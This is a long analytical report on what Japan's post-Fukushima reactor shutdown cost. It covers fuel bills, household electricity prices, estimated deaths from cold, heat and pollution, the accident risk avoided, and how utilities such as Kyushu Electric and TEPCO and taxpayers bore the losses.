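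In July 2016, the Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese research body that favors nuclear power, gave a rule of thumb that leaving 1 gigawatt of nuclear capacity idle for a year adds 60 billion yen to fuel costs, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Japanese institute sees 19 reactor restarts by March 2018*. At a capacity factor of 80%, this is 8.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, between the ministry's figures for fiscal 2014 and 2015. Applied to the output lost in fiscal 2013, the rule gives 2.3 trillion yen, well short of 3.6 trillion, because oil and gas were more expensive in 2013. The estimate rises to 2.7 trillion yen at a capacity factor of 67%, which is what Japan's reactors achieved in fiscal 2010.

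METI's own rule of thumb in 2013 was 90 billion yen per large reactor, which fits its estimate for that year if the reactor ran at about 75% of capacity. In the minutes of the committee that reviewed the figure, METI's *総合資源エネルギー調査会 基本政策分科会 電力需給検証小委員会（第3回）* (2013), a member complained that the number had been given without explanation and might be repeated without context, and wanted a footnote showing the calculation.

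A later IEEJ outlook estimated that generating 99 terawatt-hours of nuclear power in fiscal 2018, rather than 32, would save 700 billion yen, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan to benefit from reactor restarts, says IEEJ*. This is 10.4 yen per additional kilowatt-hour, about twice the difference in METI's estimate for fiscal 2016. The formula is sound enough, but using it requires guessing the price of oil.

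### Whether the estimate is too high

The best-known objection came from the Japan Renewable Energy Foundation, a think tank that promotes renewable energy and is now called the Renewable Energy Institute. In *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?* (2014), the foundation pointed out that the increase in fossil generation was about 30% smaller than METI assumed, because people had saved electricity. Counting only the fossil power that companies actually added, it put the cost at 2.4 trillion yen for fiscal 2013, or 1.6 trillion without the rise in fuel prices and the fall of the yen.

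The gap between METI's calculation and the actual increase in fossil-fuel generation widened as demand fell and solar grew. In *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?*, Wakeyama (2015) found that the companies generated 163.8 terawatt-hours more from fossil fuels in fiscal 2014 than in fiscal 2010, while METI used 274.8 in its calculation. At METI's fuel prices, the extra cost was 1.8 trillion yen instead of 3.4 trillion.

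Both figures can be right. The foundation measured how much more the companies spent on fuel than before the accident, while METI estimated how much less they would have spent with the reactors running. If the reactors had produced their usual 274.8 terawatt-hours in fiscal 2014, with the same demand and solar output, fossil generation would have been 111 terawatt-hours below its fiscal 2010 level instead of 164 above it. The reactors would have reduced fuel use further than the electricity savings and solar panels did alone. METI's estimate is the right one to use when a government is deciding whether to restart a reactor.

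That is the best reply to the foundation, but it only works if the savings and the solar panels would have come anyway, and many of them would not have. The government asked people to save power because the reactors were off, and higher prices also led them to use less. With the reactors running, Japan would have used more electricity, so the shutdown added less fossil generation than METI assumed. Solar is less clear. The cabinet approved the feed-in tariff bill on the morning of March 11, 2011, a few hours before the earthquake, but the accident surely helped it pass parliament.

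METI in effect assumed that the shutdown caused none of the savings and new renewables, while the foundation assumed that it caused all of them. The true figure for fiscal 2014 must lie between 1.8 and 3.4 trillion yen, but nobody can say exactly where. The low end also leaves out the inconvenience of the savings, such as factory work on Sundays and offices without air conditioning. And as Wakeyama acknowledges, some of the fall in the big companies' output may reflect customers moving to other suppliers, who still had to generate the electricity.

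METI's baseline has another problem, which matters more for estimating what caution cost. It assumes the accident never happened, so it includes the output of Fukushima Daiichi itself. That plant had about a tenth of the fleet's capacity, and no government could have restarted it. The baseline also allows no time for safety work at the other plants. Removing Fukushima Daiichi alone would lower the estimate for fiscal 2013 to about 3.2 trillion yen.

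### Volume, fuel prices and the yen

Japan's fuel bill rose after 2010 partly because its power plants burned more fuel, a direct result of the shutdown. Fuel also became more expensive in dollars, and from late 2012 the yen fell, which made each dollar of fuel cost more, but neither of these changes followed directly from the shutdown.

METI split its own estimate along these lines. Of the 3.4 trillion yen for fiscal 2014, the extra volume accounted for 2.1 trillion, the weaker yen for 0.7 trillion and higher fuel prices for 0.6 trillion. Even by the ministry's method, more than a third of the total came from the oil market and the exchange rate. The foundation thought it wrong to blame these on the shutdown. However, a company that restarts a reactor avoids buying fuel at today's price, whatever caused it. Japan's own buying may also have pushed prices up, since Zissler and colleagues attribute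 the high cost of shipping LNG after the accident mainly to Japanese demand.

Price accounted for even more of the rise in the national import bill, which also covers fuel for cars, factories and heating. Between 2010 and 2013, the volume of Japan's fossil fuel imports rose by 6% and their value by 57%, according to a 2014 analysis by Kiko Network, a Japanese environmental group. The power companies burned 35% more fuel, but its value more than doubled, rising by about 4 trillion yen. At constant prices, it would have risen by about 1.5 trillion.

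Japan's trade balance went from a surplus of 6.6 trillion yen in 2010 to deficits of 2.6 trillion in 2011, 6.9 trillion in 2012 and 11.5 trillion in 2013. The 2011 deficit was its first annual deficit since 1980. World Nuclear News' *Trade figures reveal cost of Japan's nuclear shutdown* (2012) reports that fuel imports grew by 4.3 trillion yen in 2011, but the tsunami also reduced exports of cars and electronics.

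Japan's trade balance worsened by 18.1 trillion yen in the three years to 2013. METI's 3.6 trillion yen estimate of the extra fuel cost is a fifth of that, and the part due to burning more fuel, leaving out higher prices, is perhaps a ninth. The whole increase in fuel imports, for every use and at the higher prices, explains only a little over half. These figures don't support World Nuclear News's later claim that the 2013 deficit was largely due, directly and indirectly, to the extra fuel costs.

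The large figure was more useful in politics, though. Masakazu Toyoda, who headed the Institute of Energy Economics, called the 3.6 trillion yen a year a "drain of national wealth," as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Economic cost of Japan's nuclear shutdown*. The phrase is partly fair, since the money went abroad while Japan's own reactors sat idle, but it makes a cost that rose and fell with the oil price sound like a fixed loss.

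### After oil prices fell

Oil prices collapsed in the second half of 2014, and LNG prices followed, because most of Japan's gas contracts track the price of crude with a delay of three or four months. A tonne of LNG cost 87,307 yen on average in fiscal 2014 and 57,927 yen in the first months of fiscal 2015. The yen was still weakening, so the price fell even more in dollars. METI's estimate of the extra fuel cost dropped to 1.8 trillion yen for fiscal 2015 and 1.3 trillion for fiscal 2016, while almost all of the reactors were still shut down.

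In 2016, Japan imported nearly 20% more LNG than in 2010 and paid less for it. Renewable Energy Institute's *A Comparative Analysis of the Government's Estimate* (2016) forecast a total fuel bill of 3.3 trillion yen for the ten regional companies in fiscal 2016, 0.3 trillion below the bill for fiscal 2010, when the reactors were running. Idling the reactors still cost money, because running them would have reduced the bill further, but the shutdown would have looked far more affordable in 2016 than in 2013.

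After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the yen price of crude rose to about twice its fiscal 2010 level, and LNG averaged nearly 120,000 yen a tonne, about double its 2015 price. Japan's trade deficit reached a record of about 20 trillion yen. Ten reactors had returned to service by then, which reduced the need for imported fuel. METI's *Strategic Energy Plan* (2025) compares the mood to that of the 1970s oil crisis and puts spending on imported fuel at about 26 trillion yen in 2023. Spending fell to about 24 trillion yen in 2024.

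Japan's gas imports have fallen since then. *Japan's LNG love story is not over yet* (Humber, 2026) puts them at about 66 million tonnes in 2024, less than before the accident, because of solar power, lower demand and reactor restarts. Humber doubts that the decline will continue, since electricity demand is rising again and Japan is building new gas plants.

Fuel prices jumped again in 2026 because of the war in Iran. News On Japan's *Japan's Trade Deficit Doubles as Oil Prices Surge* puts the country's trade deficit for April to September at 2.8 trillion yen, about twice that of a year earlier. *日本连续6个月出现贸易逆差* (李 and 蓝, 2026) reports that in October Japan spent 60.5% more on crude than a year earlier and received 0.7% less of it. Little of that crude goes to power plants, so idle reactors explain hardly any of October's increase, but they leave Japan more exposed when gas contract prices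 follow oil prices up.

On August 26, the government responded to the Middle East crisis with an energy package that calls for the maximum use of nuclear power (Ohno 2026, *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package*). The savings from restarting a reactor depend heavily on fuel prices. The 1.3 million tonnes of LNG that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 can replace in a year would have cost about 113 billion yen at the 2014 price, 75 billion at the 2015 price and more than 150 billion in 2022. TEPCO has put off restarting Unit 7, which is the same size, until 2029 or 2030. Until then, every rise of 10,000 yen in the price of a tonne of LNG adds about 13 billion yen a year to the cost of leaving Unit 7 idle.

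## Higher prices, deaths and emissions

Power companies paid for the extra fuel, then recovered part of the cost by raising household electricity prices. From January 2011 to December 2014, the average household price rose 14% in Okinawa and 38% in the Tokyo region. Economists have used regional differences like these to estimate how many people died because they heated or cooled their homes less. They estimate thousands of deaths, more than the accident itself caused, but some steps in their analysis are doubtful.

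### How the cost reached household bills

A household's electricity bill consisted of base rates, a fuel surcharge and a levy that funded the feed-in tariff for renewable power. The base rates combined a fixed charge with a price per kilowatt-hour that rose with use. The surcharge followed the price of imported fuel and the exchange rate, but it didn't cover the extra fuel a company had to buy because its reactors were idle. To recover that expense, the company needed higher base rates, which required the economy ministry's approval. Companies had to cut their own costs before applying, so most of the increases came between 2012 and 2014, at different times in different regions.

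*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) attributes about 45% of the price increase after the accident to base rates, 35% to more expensive imported fuel and 20% to the levy. They think the accident had little effect on the last two. If they are right, the idle reactors caused less than half of the increase.

The regional figures below come from *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019). The third column shows the percentage-point increase in the main replacement fuels' share of each region's electricity.

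| Region | Nuclear share, 2010 | Main replacements by 2014 | Household price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | Gas +23, coal +7 | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | Coal +20, oil +20 | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | Gas +26, oil +12 | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | Gas +6 | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | No reactors to replace | 14% |

How much a region's prices rose depended partly on how much nuclear output it had to replace and which fuels it used instead. Shikoku lost almost as large a nuclear share as Hokkaido, but its prices rose less because it used less oil, the most expensive substitute. Tokyo had the largest price increase of the five regions, despite a smaller nuclear share than Hokkaido or Kansai. It already got 55% of its electricity from gas and oil in 2010, so rising fuel prices probably affected it more.

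Okinawa had no reactors, yet its electricity prices still rose by 14%, which gives a rough estimate of how much prices would have risen elsewhere without the shutdown. Subtracting that from the increases in other regions leaves 15 percentage points for Kansai and 24 for Tokyo, or between half and two-thirds of their increases.

### Deaths in cold weather

Neidell and colleagues studied whether higher electricity prices made people heat their homes less, and whether more people died as a result. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 35 million residents. Prices jumped whenever the ministry approved new rates, so the researchers could compare cities where electricity had just become more expensive with cities where it had not. The size of each jump depended largely on where companies had built reactors decades earlier. Changes in health or electricity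 demand are therefore unlikely to have caused the jumps.

They first estimated that a 10% price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3%. The response was clearest after two months, which makes sense because people learn the price from the following month's bill. They then sorted every hour into eight temperature ranges and looked at whether more people died in unusually cold months. Replacing a day at 15 to 19°C with one below 0°C raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.7%. Finally, they tested whether cold hours were deadlier when electricity cost more, and found that a 10% price increase made each hour below freezing about a third deadlier. The price made no clear difference in hot weather.

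By this method, freezing temperatures killed 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Higher prices caused 320 of those deaths a year, or 1,280 over the four years. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere had the same weather and reacted in the same way to cold and to prices. The true figure could be higher because smaller towns have older populations, or lower because many northern households heat with kerosene.

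The main weakness is that most of these cities have very few freezing hours. Temperatures fell below 0°C for about 2,000 hours a year in Sapporo, in Hokkaido, but for only 43 hours in the Tokyo region's cities and 31 in Kansai's. Hours between 0°C and 4°C are much more common and also raise death rates, yet the researchers found no sign that higher prices made them deadlier. If people were leaving the heating off to save money, higher prices should have had some effect at 3°C. The result holds when the researchers leave out Sapporo, but it then depends on even fewer freezing hours.

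In the final calculation, the researchers attribute the whole price increase to the shutdown, which makes the total too high. But they also make it too low by counting only each year's new increase, although people were still paying for the earlier ones. If prices rose evenly over the four years, counting each year's full rise since 2010 would multiply the total by about 2.5.

The comparison with deaths from the accident is less convincing than the estimate of deaths from higher prices. Neidell and colleagues cite a projection that radiation will eventually kill 130 people, and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015. In their introduction, they compare their estimate only with the 130. Including the evacuation deaths brings the accident's toll to about 1,360, slightly more than the estimated 1,280 deaths from higher prices in the 21 cities. The claim that higher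 prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the national extrapolation, as Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) acknowledge in a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank.

An early version of the paper went further and suggested that ending nuclear production had caused more harm than good. World Nuclear News used that claim in its headline, *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, but the researchers left the claim out of their 2022 revision. They were right to, because stopping other reactors could not save the victims of an accident that had already happened. Judging the shutdown would require comparing the deaths from higher prices with any deaths it prevented by averting later accidents.

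### Deaths in hot weather

He and Tanaka studied the power-saving campaigns as a whole, including the price increases. They measured each campaign's strength by the percentage by which the government hoped or expected a region to cut its summer electricity use. This percentage averaged 10% in Kansai, 3.4% in the Nagoya area and 8.2% nationally from 2011 to 2015. Air conditioning accounted for nearly half of household electricity use in summer, and the government asked people to set it to 28°C or use a fan instead. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

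They then looked at monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the tsunami hit hardest. Hot days became deadlier where the savings percentage was higher. A day with an average temperature above 30°C caused 0.09 deaths per 100,000 people without a campaign and 0.25 with the average campaign. The extra deaths were among people over 65. Ambulance trips for heatstroke on such days rose by 49%. The total came to about 7,710 early deaths a year, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan. About 60% of the early deaths occurred in summer.

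As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the savings percentages among prefectures and months 1,000 times. Only about 1% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also found no sign that regions with stronger campaigns had lost doctors or nurses.

But people experience, on average, only about three days a year with a mean temperature above 30°C, compared with about 55 between 25°C and 30°C. Based on He and Tanaka's coefficients, these milder days account for roughly nine-tenths of the extra summer deaths. The estimated effect on those days depends heavily on how long after the heat the researchers keep counting deaths. The table shows the extra deaths per 100,000 people that an average campaign caused for each hot day.

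| Deaths counted | Day averaging 25–30°C | Day averaging above 30°C |
|---|---|---|
| Same month | 0.004 | 0.077 |
| Same month and the next | 0.014 | 0.106 |
| Same month and the next two | 0.065 | 0.152 |

For the milder days, only the bottom figure differs clearly from zero, and it is about 16 times the top one. That is hard to believe, because heat usually kills within days. The effect above 30°C is more credible because much of it appears in the same month. Counting only same-month deaths above 30°C would give about 300 a year nationwide.

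The measure of the campaigns also has a problem, because the government had stopped setting numerical targets by the summer of 2013. He and Tanaka's *Online Appendix for Energy Saving May Kill* includes a translation of a 2015 poster that sets no mandatory goal, lists "expected" savings, such as 12.2% for Tokyo, and advises older people to be careful. The percentages for the later years seem to show how much the ministry thought people would save out of habit. Yet the effect on deaths was largest from 2013 to 2015, after official pressure had eased. The researchers got a similar result when they replaced the percentages with the share of each region's electricity that idle reactors used to supply. This supports the finding, but anything else that changed in the nuclear regions after 2011 could produce the same pattern.

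*Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite for the first two summers. It compared daily deaths before and after the earthquake, using the warm months of 2008 to 2012. Before the earthquake, in the 15 prefectures where electricity use later fell by more than 10%, the risk of dying was 17% higher in extreme heat than at a typical warm-season temperature. Afterward, it was 6% higher. In the other 32 prefectures, it barely changed, going from 5% to 7%. The researchers also checked whether heat in Tokyo was deadlier on days when people saved more electricity, and found no difference.

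Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatstroke advice accompanying the campaigns may have protected people. The unusually hot summer of 2010 might also have made the earlier period look worse. Their data cover only two summers after the accident and combine household electricity use with that of factories and offices, so they can't rule out harm to people who stopped cooling their homes.

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Kim and colleagues count deaths within ten days of the heat and stop in 2012, while He and Tanaka find most of their effect in later years and over longer delays. He and Tanaka have released their *Data and Code for Energy Saving May Kill*, but no one seems to have published an independent replication. Until someone does, the estimate of 7,710 deaths a year is too uncertain to use as the shutdown's death toll.

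Adding that figure to the estimate for cold weather would also be wrong. He and Tanaka's total covers everything that came with the campaigns, including higher prices, and about 40% of the deaths in it fall outside the summer, so it should already include the winter deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to prices. He and Tanaka convert Neidell and colleagues' result to about 1,100 deaths a year nationwide, a seventh of their own total. They estimate that prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in summer electricity use. The effects of prices and campaigns are hard to separate because the regions that depended most on reactors tended to get both large price increases and strong campaigns.

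The idle reactors weren't the only reason for the campaigns, either. The tsunami had damaged other power plants, so Tokyo would have had to save electricity in 2011 anyway. Without the savings, there might have been blackouts during a heat wave, which would also have killed people. But the government could have done more to protect those at risk. Poor households received energy allowances, but according to Neidell and colleagues, the amounts stayed the same while prices rose.

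### Emissions and air pollution

*Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (Kharecha and Sato, 2019) estimates that the extra coal and gas Japan burned from 2011 to 2017 released 480 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as all of the country's fossil fuel use released in five months of 2017. Over those seven years, Japan generated a total of 155 terawatt-hours more from coal and 633 more from gas than if output from each had stayed at its 2010 level.

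They estimate that the extra air pollution caused about 2,300 deaths over the seven years, with a range of 1,150 to 2,990. Coal supplied a fifth of the extra electricity but accounts for about four-fifths of the estimated deaths, because they assume 12 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.77 for gas. They leave out oil, which replaced almost as much nuclear output as gas did in the first years, so both totals are probably too low.

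They also count only the actual growth in fossil generation, as the Japan Renewable Energy Foundation did for fuel costs. METI's method, which estimates what running the reactors would have avoided, gives a larger figure. Applying Kharecha and Sato's emission rates to the ministry's breakdown for fiscal 2013 gives about 166 million tonnes for that year alone, roughly a seventh of the country's annual emissions. The power-saving campaigns offset some of the increase, cutting emissions by 43 million tonnes a year according to an estimate by He and Tanaka.

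The death rate for coal is the weakest part of the pollution estimate. Kharecha and Sato start from another study's figure for deaths caused by Japanese power plants in 2010. They assign 86% of those deaths to coal, because coal causes that share of the sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide pollution from power plants in the United States. Japan has a different mix of plants, so coal's share there could be quite different.

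He and Tanaka found no measurable rise in soot or sulfur dioxide in regions with stronger campaigns. They suggest that Japan's strict pollution standards or the distance between power plants and cities may explain this. But pollution can drift a long way, so a comparison between regions could miss a small increase spread across the country.

Kharecha and Sato also estimate that Japan could have prevented up to 21,000 deaths by 2017 if it had kept its reactors running and cut coal power by the same amount instead. This much larger figure supports a fair criticism of relying on coal, but it doesn't measure the harm done by the shutdown, because most of those deaths would have happened even with the reactors running.

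Emissions fell after 2013 as renewable power grew and people used less energy. By 2017, Japan's total emissions from fossil fuels had returned to their 2010 level, though its power plants still emitted about 10% more than before the accident.

### The accident risk avoided

The benefit of the shutdown was a lower chance of another serious accident. In 2011, operators had not yet built higher seawalls or installed enough backup power at the other plants. Fuel in an idle reactor still needs cooling, but after a few months of shutdown, operators have much longer to restore it if the power fails.

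None of these studies estimates how much risk the shutdown avoided. Neidell and colleagues acknowledge that a meltdown can be catastrophic and that the next one might release more radiation over more people, but they don't give a probability. Kharecha and Sato include accidents in the death rate they use for nuclear power, but that rate is a general average, which is little help in judging a Japanese reactor whose owner may have underestimated the local tsunami risk. The government's stress tests also did not estimate how likely a disaster was.

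Past accident rates give a crude estimate of how many deaths the shutdown prevented by avoiding another accident. By 2011, the world's power reactors had accumulated about 14,000 years of operation and had two accidents given the highest international severity rating, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Japan's 48 reactors outside Fukushima Daiichi would have added at most about 190 years of operation in four years. At the worldwide rate, the chance of another such accident in those four years would be about 3%. Japan's own rate was higher, at one accident in about 1,500 years of operation, which implies a chance of about 12%. If the next accident killed as many people as Fukushima, about 1,360, the shutdown would have prevented between 40 and 160 deaths on average.

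That is far below the 4,500 deaths that Neidell and colleagues estimate for the same four years, and also below the toll from air pollution, which works out at about 1,300 deaths over four years. Even if the price study is badly wrong, keeping all the reactors off for that long probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

The conclusion could change if the next accident were much worse. One that killed ten times as many people, perhaps near a large city with the wind blowing inland, would raise the upper figure to about 1,600. Reactors with known weaknesses may also have been more dangerous than past averages suggest. Fukushima also forced mass evacuations and contaminated farmland and fisheries, and avoiding a repeat of that is worth a lot even if few lives are at stake.

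The risk also varied greatly between plants. For Hamaoka, the government estimated an 87% chance of an earthquake over 30 years, which implies about a 24% chance in the first four years if the risk was spread evenly. The case for stopping Hamaoka was therefore much stronger than the case for stopping a plant on a coast where earthquakes are less likely, although these figures are for an earthquake, not a meltdown.

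The benefit of delaying restarts also shrank as operators made their plants safer. Each safety measure that Kansai Electric completed at Ohi, for example, reduced the risk of running the reactors there, but another idle year still required just as much replacement electricity.

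## Who paid for the idle plants

Customers paid most of the cost of Japan's idle reactors through higher electricity prices. Shareholders took heavy losses until those prices rose, while the power companies kept repaying their lenders. The government rescued several of the companies, above all TEPCO, but most of the money it gave TEPCO paid for the Fukushima accident rather than for idle reactors.

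### One company's accounts

Kyushu Electric, the regional power company for southwestern Japan, idled all six of its reactors even though it had no accident and the tsunami left them undamaged. The last one stopped on December 25, 2011, and none of the company's electricity was nuclear for the next two fiscal years.

These figures, in billions of yen, come from Kyushu Electric Power's *Annual Report 2014* (2014) and cover the parent company.

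| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,388 | 1,407 | 1,449 | 1,683 |
| Fuel | 285 | 520 | 680 | 754 |
| Electricity bought from others | 137 | 206 | 270 | 315 |
| Staff | 163 | 168 | 152 | 114 |
| Maintenance | 176 | 176 | 148 | 103 |
| Depreciation | 198 | 202 | 180 | 172 |
| Net profit or loss | 20 | −175 | −338 | −91 |
| Equity at year-end | 968 | 767 | 429 | 341 |

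By fiscal 2013, Kyushu Electric was spending 470 billion yen a year more on fuel than before the accident. It was also buying more electricity from others, though some of that was renewable power that the feed-in tariff required it to buy. Its fixed costs continued, including depreciation, which spreads the cost of a plant over its life. The company cut staff costs by 30% and maintenance costs by 41%, but together these cuts covered only about a quarter of the extra fuel cost.

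Kyushu's revenue hardly changed for two years because the company needed the economy ministry's approval to raise its base rates. Revenue rose by 234 billion yen in fiscal 2013, once it had higher rates, and the loss shrank. Higher fuel surcharges and renewable energy payments also contributed to the increase, and the company sold property and securities to reduce the loss further.

In March 2013, Kyushu had 429 billion yen of equity, which is the value of a company's assets in its accounts minus its debts. Another 15 months of losses at that year's rate would have used up that equity.

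The group was also short of cash. An electricity company's daily business normally brings in more cash than it uses, and the surplus pays for new plants. In fiscal 2012, according to Kyushu Electric Power's *Annual Report 2013* (2013), the group's operations used 135 billion yen more than they brought in. The group raised 412 billion yen, mainly by borrowing, to cover this shortfall, pay for investments and build up a reserve. Over three years, its interest-bearing debt rose by half, from 2.1 trillion to 3.1 trillion yen.

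Kyushu's annual interest bill rose much less than its debt, from 34 to 39 billion yen, so its average interest rate fell. Rates were falling throughout Japan, but lenders also don't seem to have feared a default. They could reasonably expect the ministry to let Kyushu charge its customers more.

Not knowing when the reactors would restart made the reported losses worse. A company can usually deduct a loss from later profits and pay less tax on them. It can count this future saving as an asset only if it can show that the profits are likely to come. In fiscal 2011, the Kyushu Electric Power group reduced a pre-tax loss of 215 billion yen by recording a tax credit of 49 billion. The next year, it lost 334 billion before tax but recorded a credit of only 2 billion, mainly because it decided not to record some of these assets. At the previous year's ratio, the credit would have been about 76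 billion. In the spring of 2014, the company gave investors no profit forecast because it couldn't estimate its fuel costs without restart dates.

Kyushu Electric lost money again in fiscal 2014, but in fiscal 2015 it made about 91 billion yen before one-off items and tax. In its 2016 social-responsibility report, it credited cost cutting, the return of Sendai-1 and 2, and lower fuel prices. The company also benefited from a delay in the fuel surcharge, because it had not yet passed all of the fall in fuel prices on to customers.

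### Losses and rescues in the rest of the industry

In fiscal 2012, the worst year, eight of the nine regional companies with reactors lost money. Together they lost about 1.6 trillion yen, including 0.7 trillion at TEPCO. For comparison, METI estimated the extra fuel cost that year at 3.1 trillion yen.

Some companies recovered in fiscal 2013, but Kyushu, Kansai and Hokkaido Electric each reported a third straight annual loss. Kansai lost 97.4 billion yen even though it had raised its rates in May 2013. Saito reported that Kansai's president, Makoto Yagi, said the company might have no reactor running for some time and that another rate increase might be inevitable.

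Kyushu and Hokkaido turned to the government-owned Development Bank of Japan, which agreed to buy 100 billion yen of new preferred shares in Kyushu and 50 billion yen in Hokkaido, according to World Nuclear News' *Cash injections to aid Japanese utilities*. Kyushu's preferred shares worked much like a loan. They paid a fixed 3.5% a year, gave the bank no vote and could not be converted into ordinary shares, and Kyushu could buy them back for cash. But they counted as equity, which delayed the point at which Kyushu's losses would exceed its equity.

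Kyushu planned to spend all of the money on safety work at its nuclear plants, so the bank was financing a restart that the company would have had trouble paying for alone. Kyushu's ordinary shareholders, who used to receive 60 yen a share each year, had by then gone two years without a dividend.

### What the state paid for at TEPCO

TEPCO had losses from both the accident and its idle reactors, and the two are easy to confuse in its accounts. In July 2012, a public fund set up after the accident bought 1 trillion yen of new TEPCO shares and took just over half of the votes. That money protected the company against all of its losses, so there is no clean way to divide it between the accident and the idle reactors.

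The compensation money is separate and much larger. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) describes a November 2026 review of it by Japan's Board of Audit. By March 2026, TEPCO had paid 11.7 trillion yen to evacuees and businesses and for decontamination, and 11.5 trillion of that came from the state. The government gives the public fund special bonds, which the fund cashes when TEPCO has claims to pay. The government borrows from banks to provide the cash.

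The fund is supposed to pay the money back from several sources:

- All nuclear operators together contribute 194.6 billion yen a year. TEPCO's share is 67.5 billion, so the other companies pay 127 billion a year toward an accident at a plant they didn't own.
- TEPCO pays an additional sum that depends on its results. It was zero for fiscal 2022, 230 billion yen for 2023 and 40 billion for 2025.
- The state pays for the storage of contaminated soil.
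- The fund can sell its TEPCO shares, but so far it has sold none.

It had returned 3.6 trillion yen from its results up to fiscal 2024. The auditors calculated that repayment would end in fiscal 2050 if everything went as planned, and in 2065 if TEPCO's extra payments and share price did not change. The plan assumes the shares will sell for an average of 1,500 yen, but they averaged 615 yen in fiscal 2025.

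Taxpayers pay the interest in the meantime. This cost little while Japanese interest rates were close to zero, and the total up to March 2026 was about 51 billion yen. At that month's rates, it would cost about 102 billion yen a year.

None of these trillions of yen paid for idle plants, because TEPCO would have owed the compensation even if every other reactor in Japan had kept running. Its latest results, *2025年度決算について*, list disaster losses separately from ordinary earnings. In fiscal 2025, TEPCO earned 417 billion yen before special items, then booked a special disaster loss of 914 billion yen and ended the year with a loss of 454 billion yen.

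Restarting a reactor cuts TEPCO's fuel bill, which raises its profits and allows it to repay the state sooner. As TEPCO's main shareholder and creditor, the government has therefore had a direct financial interest since 2012 in restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, while its regulator was deciding whether the plant was safe.

### Upkeep

In fiscal 2014, when no reactor ran, the nine regional companies spent about 1.4 trillion yen on their idle nuclear plants, according to The Japan Times (2015). TEPCO spent 549 billion yen, Kansai 299 billion and Kyushu 136 billion. That is about 50 billion yen for each of TEPCO's 11 reactors outside Fukushima Daiichi, 27 billion for each of Kansai's and 23 billion for each of Kyushu's. Replacing the output of a 1-gigawatt reactor cost about 86 billion yen that year, calculated by METI's method.

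Adding upkeep to the replacement fuel cost overstates the cost of the shutdown, because the companies would have paid most of the upkeep with the reactors running, too. Upkeep matters when comparing keeping a reactor idle with retiring it, since it is roughly what Japan paid each year to keep a restart possible.

The highest estimate of that price comes from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo. CNIC's *何も生み出さなかった 10兆円* (2020) started with the 15.4 trillion yen listed in the companies' accounts as nuclear generating costs from fiscal 2011 to 2019, then subtracted the share for reactors that were producing power. The remaining 10.4 trillion yen was almost as much as customers paid under the renewable energy levy from 2012 to 2019. But the accounts include depreciation on plants the companies had built long before, and retiring those plants would not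 have recovered that money. Earlier retirements would therefore have saved much less than 10.4 trillion yen.

The spending at Hamaoka has so far produced nothing. On September 14, 2026, Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart the plant, more than 15 years after agreeing to stop it. J-CAST ニュース's *浜岡原発のデータ不正に12億円の料金過大徴収 中部電力「不祥事まみれ」でも揺るがない経営、賃上げも続く* (2026) describes this as effectively the end of the restart plan, but notes that the data scandal has barely affected Chubu's business.

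### Safety upgrades

The companies also had to rebuild parts of their plants to meet regulations introduced in 2013. By 2020, their own estimates of the cost had passed 5 trillion yen. METI's October 2024 review of generating costs, which drew on estimates for 27 reactors at 16 plants, noted that the cost had risen further.

Five trillion yen spread over 27 reactors is about 185 billion yen each. At fiscal 2013 fuel prices, a 1-gigawatt reactor saved 96 billion yen a year, so it would have earned back that sum in about two years. At fiscal 2016 prices, it would have taken more than five. These payback times help explain why the companies kept spending when they were already losing money, and they show how much the companies were betting on the price of gas.

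Customers pay for the upgrades over many years, because the work adds to the assets on which regulators let a company earn a return. When Tohoku Electric filed its price application in January 2023, none of its reactors had restarted. The approved assets in the application had grown by 546 billion yen since the previous one, and nuclear safety work was a main reason. The return that customers owed rose by 12.4 billion yen a year, even though the permitted rate had fallen slightly.

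A newer scheme spreads the cost beyond a company's own customers. Since fiscal 2023, the government has held auctions in which low-carbon power plants compete for a guaranteed income. In principle, winners are paid for their capacity for 20 years, according to JEPIC's *The Electric Power Industry in Japan 2024* (2024). Kawaguchi (2025) reported in a series for the Mainichi newspaper that four nuclear plants, one of them TEPCO's, have won this support and that the money comes from electricity bills nationwide.

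### The accounting changes and the first retirements

Retiring a reactor with no hope of restarting would have ended most of its upkeep, but under the accounting rules of 2011 it would also have meant a large, immediate loss for the owner. As long as a reactor might run again, its owner could list it as an asset worth tens of billions of yen. When the owner retired it, the company had to record most of that value as a loss, along with any shortfall in the money set aside for dismantling it.

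Idling made the shortfall bigger. Companies set aside decommissioning money in proportion to the electricity each reactor produced, so they set aside very little for idle reactors. Kyushu's yearly decommissioning charge fell from 7.5 billion yen in fiscal 2010 to 2.6 billion in 2012.

A company that had already lost much of its equity couldn't afford many such write-offs. Ritsumeikan University published estimates of what would have happened if Japan had permanently closed every reactor in fiscal 2013. In one scenario, seven of the nine companies would have had liabilities greater than their assets.

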